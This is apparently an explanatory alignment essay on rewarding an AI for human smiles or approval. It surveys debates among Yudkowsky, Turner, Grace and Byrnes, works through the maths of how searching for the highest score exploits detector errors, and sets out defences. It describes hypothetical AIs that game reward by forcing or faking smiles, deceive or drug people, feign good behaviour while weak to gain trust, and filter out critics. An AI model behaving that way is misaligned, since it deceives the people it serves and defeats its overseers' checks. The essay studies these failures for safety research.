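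Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had always expected a capable AI to understand what people mean, and had doubted only that it would care. A language model that wanted only high ratings from people would still give the right answer about smiley faces, because people would rate that answer highly. This defence is only partly convincing. The essay describes the real problem as communicating the boundaries of categories such as "good", and language models have learned such boundaries much better than it leads a reader to expect.

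But *Magical Categories* contains another argument, which doesn't depend on misclassification. Suppose Hibbard's machine learned exactly which human expressions count as smiles. It would behave well while it was weak, because it could get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it was powerful enough, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies of them. It could know that nobody was happy, but its reward would come from the smiles. A reader added that even the early good behaviour might be a trick, because the few smiles a weak machine could earn honestly would be trivial compared with what it could get later. Its main reason to please its programmers would be to win their trust.

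Image generators led to a similar dispute. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compared learning human values to learning what faces look like. Programs had learned to generate convincing faces without leaving out anything important, so AI might learn values equally well. Critics answered that the picture such a system would rate as the most face-like of all possible pictures wouldn't look much like a human face. Defenders replied that generators don't work this way. One defender gave a well-known generator the most probable of its possible random inputs, and it produced an ordinary face.

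The two sides were describing different tasks. A generator produces pictures typical of those it learned from. An AI that maximises smiles searches for whatever scores highest, much like older programs that altered a picture to raise a classifier's score and produced nightmarish images. Designers could make an AI plan more like a generator by having it favour plans that resemble what people have done before. This would make it less likely to find bizarre ways of producing smiles, but also less likely to find good ideas that nobody has had.

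### Would the AI want smiles at all?

In 2022 Turner questioned whether a reward for smiles would make an AI want smiles. He imagined someone who watches an agent through a webcam and presses a reward button whenever it makes them smile. The agent is a large neural network that eventually becomes generally intelligent through training. Turner asked what would go wrong after that.

One common answer was that the agent would kill the person and press the button forever, which Turner thought improbable. Another was that it would paralyse the person's face into a smile, which he thought assumed far too much about what the agent had come to value. In his view, rewards strengthen whatever computations led to them, so the agent would probably develop many habits tied to particular situations, such as telling a joke when someone is nearby. He was 80 percent confident that it is very hard to train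 an agent to care only about a simple quantity like the number of happy people. He still expected something to go wrong, though perhaps nothing horrible.

Some commenters replied that training favours compact solutions, and that a general problem-solver with a simple goal is more compact than a huge collection of habits. Others doubted that neural networks favour compactness of this kind. One commenter had often used such scenarios to show that nobody knew how to rule them out, and that something equally bad but harder to foresee might therefore happen. The commenter did not expect any of the scenarios themselves to come true.

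If Turner is right, an AI trained on smiles is less likely to pursue them single-mindedly. That wouldn't make smiles a better reward, because training would still strengthen flattery and other tricks whenever they produced smiles.

### Three ways to get a smile without earning it

The disasters in this debate include three kinds of failure. In the first, the cue doesn't come from a real person but from something like a smiley face, a doll or a generated video. In the second, a real person smiles without approving, perhaps out of politeness or because a machine controls their facial muscles. In the third, the person does approve, but only because the AI has deceived or drugged them. Loosemore quotes the psychologist Gary Marcus, who imagined a computer that maximises human pleasure by putting everybody on a dopamine drip.

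A better detector could learn to reject dolls and, with more difficulty, forced smiles. It can't do much about deception, because a deceived person's smile, pleasure and approval are all genuine. The person would withdraw their approval if they learned what the AI had done, but their face can't show that while they don't know.

Waiting longer before judging the AI doesn't solve this either. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that an AI motivated by people's immediate approval will tell them what they want to hear, while one motivated by their eventual approval will try to brainwash them. Suppose people ask an AI how to make later AIs safe. Experts disagree about this, so many intelligent people must find wrong answers convincing, and an AI that wanted to please could give one of those answers. Judging the answer years later would give people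 time to discover the mistake, but it would also give the AI time to stop them from discovering it.

### How a search finds the detector's mistakes

Even a fairly good detector can become unreliable when an AI searches through many options for the highest score. Suppose each option has

$$\text{score} = \text{approval} + \text{error}$$

Here "approval" means approval the person would still give after learning the truth, so flattery, drugs and fake faces all count as error. Suppose approval and error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum, the score, then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the best of 1,000 options scores about $3.24 \times 1.41 = 4.6$ on average. Approval and error contribute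 equally to the score, so the winner's approval averages only half of this, about 2.3.

Someone who could see approval directly would have found an option with 3.24. Still, 2.3 is far better than a random choice, and searching a million options would raise it to about 3.4. So a noisy detector isn't always a disaster. More generally, if scores and approval both follow bell curves, the winner's average approval is

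$$r \times m$$

where $r$ is the correlation between score and approval, and $m$ is the average highest value among that many standard normal draws. In the example $r$ is 0.71. If it were only 0.31, the average correlation between people's expressions and their measured emotions, the best of 1,000 options would have an approval of about 1.0.

The outcome is much worse if the error has heavy tails, meaning that enormous errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. If the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, a standard example, the highest-scoring of 1,000 options typically scores in the hundreds, and nearly all of that score is error. That option's approval averages less than 0.01, hardly better than an option chosen at random, and searching through more options brings it even closer to the average.

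If approval had heavier tails than error, the highest-scoring option would get most of its score from approval. But there is probably a limit to how much a single act can please anyone, and hardly any limit to how many smiling faces a powerful machine could manufacture. A superintelligence might have many options with enormous errors, whereas the program that drew amusing cats had none.

### Defences against false approval

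Combining several cues helps if their errors are independent. In the bell-curve example, averaging four equally good detectors, say for the face, voice, posture and choice of words, raises the actual approval of the top-scoring option out of 1,000 from 2.3 to 2.9. If half of the variance of each detector's error is common to all four, the approval rises only to 2.5, and adding more detectors of this kind can't raise it above about 2.6. When an AI lies to someone about having finished a job, the person's face and voice become happier together. The detectors then all make the same error, so combining them doesn't help.

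Checking whether a smile depends on what the AI does would catch other fakes. A permanent smile should fail this contingency check, which infants seem to apply to an unresponsive face. But responsive fakes can pass, and so can smiles won by flattery, since the person smiles after a compliment and not at other times. The AI also needs a reason to run the check. An infant has one if it finds an unresponsive face unrewarding, but a machine that gets the same reward from a fake would only lose reward by exposing it. Designers would have to make the reward itself depend on the result of the check.

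Engineers could also put the detector out of the AI's reach, so that the AI couldn't edit the camera's picture or rewrite the program that scores it. But the AI could still change what is in front of the camera. Byrnes notes that powerful people tend to surround themselves with flatterers, although they can't alter their own brain circuits for approval. They choose their company, and the people around them have their own reasons to please. Byrnes suggests using video classifiers to restrict whose approval counts, which would stop an AI from looking for an easier audience. But its designers would have much less control over how it won the approval of the people they chose.

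Another possibility is a learned model that recognises and discounts fakes, as adults do when they know that a person can't see them. The taxi that treated observers' smiles only as evidence had a simple form of this protection. But a learned model discounts only the fakes it has learned to recognise, and a powerful AI could invent new ones. The model would have to keep learning, which leads to a problem that *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma".

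Suppose an AI learns its gut reactions from a system that labels situations as good or bad. If learning continues forever, new technology will eventually produce situations that the system labels wrongly, and the AI will learn from those labels. If learning stops, the AI's understanding of the world will keep changing until its old reactions no longer mean what they used to. Hibbard's two plans roughly match these options, since the 2001 recogniser was fixed and the 2004 recogniser would have kept relearning from people. Byrnes finds both options unacceptable but leans toward continued learning, because that is how people's values already work.

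### Keeping attention on real people

The remaining defence is to keep the AI's learned sense of approval tied to encounters with real people. In Byrnes's circuit, innate detectors draw attention to a person who is present, and the reaction to that person corrects the learner's expectation. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* adds that a real trigger usually produces a stronger reaction than the expectation of it, as when encountering a spider is worse than nervously expecting one. Imagined praise is likewise fainter than real praise. If a machine worked like this, it would have a reason to prefer people's real reactions to imagined ones.

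However, a learner's attention depends partly on what it finds pleasant, and disapproval is unpleasant. Byrnes lists five ways in which someone's disapproval can fail to register, and thinks people are motivated to bring them about. For example, someone whose friends dislike their hobbies may stop mentioning the hobbies or find new friends. Byrnes has also suggested design choices that might help with the first four in a machine.

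| Why disapproval doesn't register | What designers might do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The learner isn't paying attention to the person | Make paying attention to people rewarding | It attends mostly to people who are pleased |
| It pays attention, but in a way that doesn't trigger the social reflex | Trigger the reflex with detectors of faces and voices | It deals with people through reports and figures |
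| It sees the person as an enemy | Fix the friend-or-enemy setting at "friend" | Without spite of its own, it may misread spite in others |
| It sees the person as unimportant | Choose whose approval matters | Everyone else's disapproval counts for little |
| It wrongly believes that the person is pleased | Ask people directly as well as reading their faces | They may be polite, afraid or deceived |

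Power makes most of these failures easier. An ordinary person can't avoid every critic, but an AI that controlled a company's communications could arrange to hear only from satisfied customers. Byrnes worries that approval keeps people honest partly because they might get caught. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone finding out and feels ashamed. A superintelligence could find lies that nobody could realistically discover, so shame might no longer restrain it.

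He also considers the opposite view. People also want to live up to their own idea of a good person, even when nobody is watching. Some care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. Since they only imagine the judge's reaction, they have no reason to brainwash anyone to get it. An AI with this kind of pride might refuse to win approval by deception, which is the failure that better detectors can't prevent.

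But such pride may itself need occasional correction by real people. Byrnes observes that people start to behave badly or irrationally when they have no social contact or hold unchecked power over others. He offers Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. One politician is weak evidence, and Lee had far less power than a superintelligence might have.

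Byrnes is very concerned that approval reward won't work in a powerful AI, though he has no proof that it can't. He expects an AI that wants a particular person's approval to learn to *seem* honest before it learns to be honest, because how it comes across affects that person's reaction immediately. The plan he currently favours would keep some reward for real people's approval but rely more on an innate dislike of being confused. He hopes this dislike would grow into pride in finding out the truth and sharing it, even when it is unwelcome. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that every other plan he can think of seems worse.
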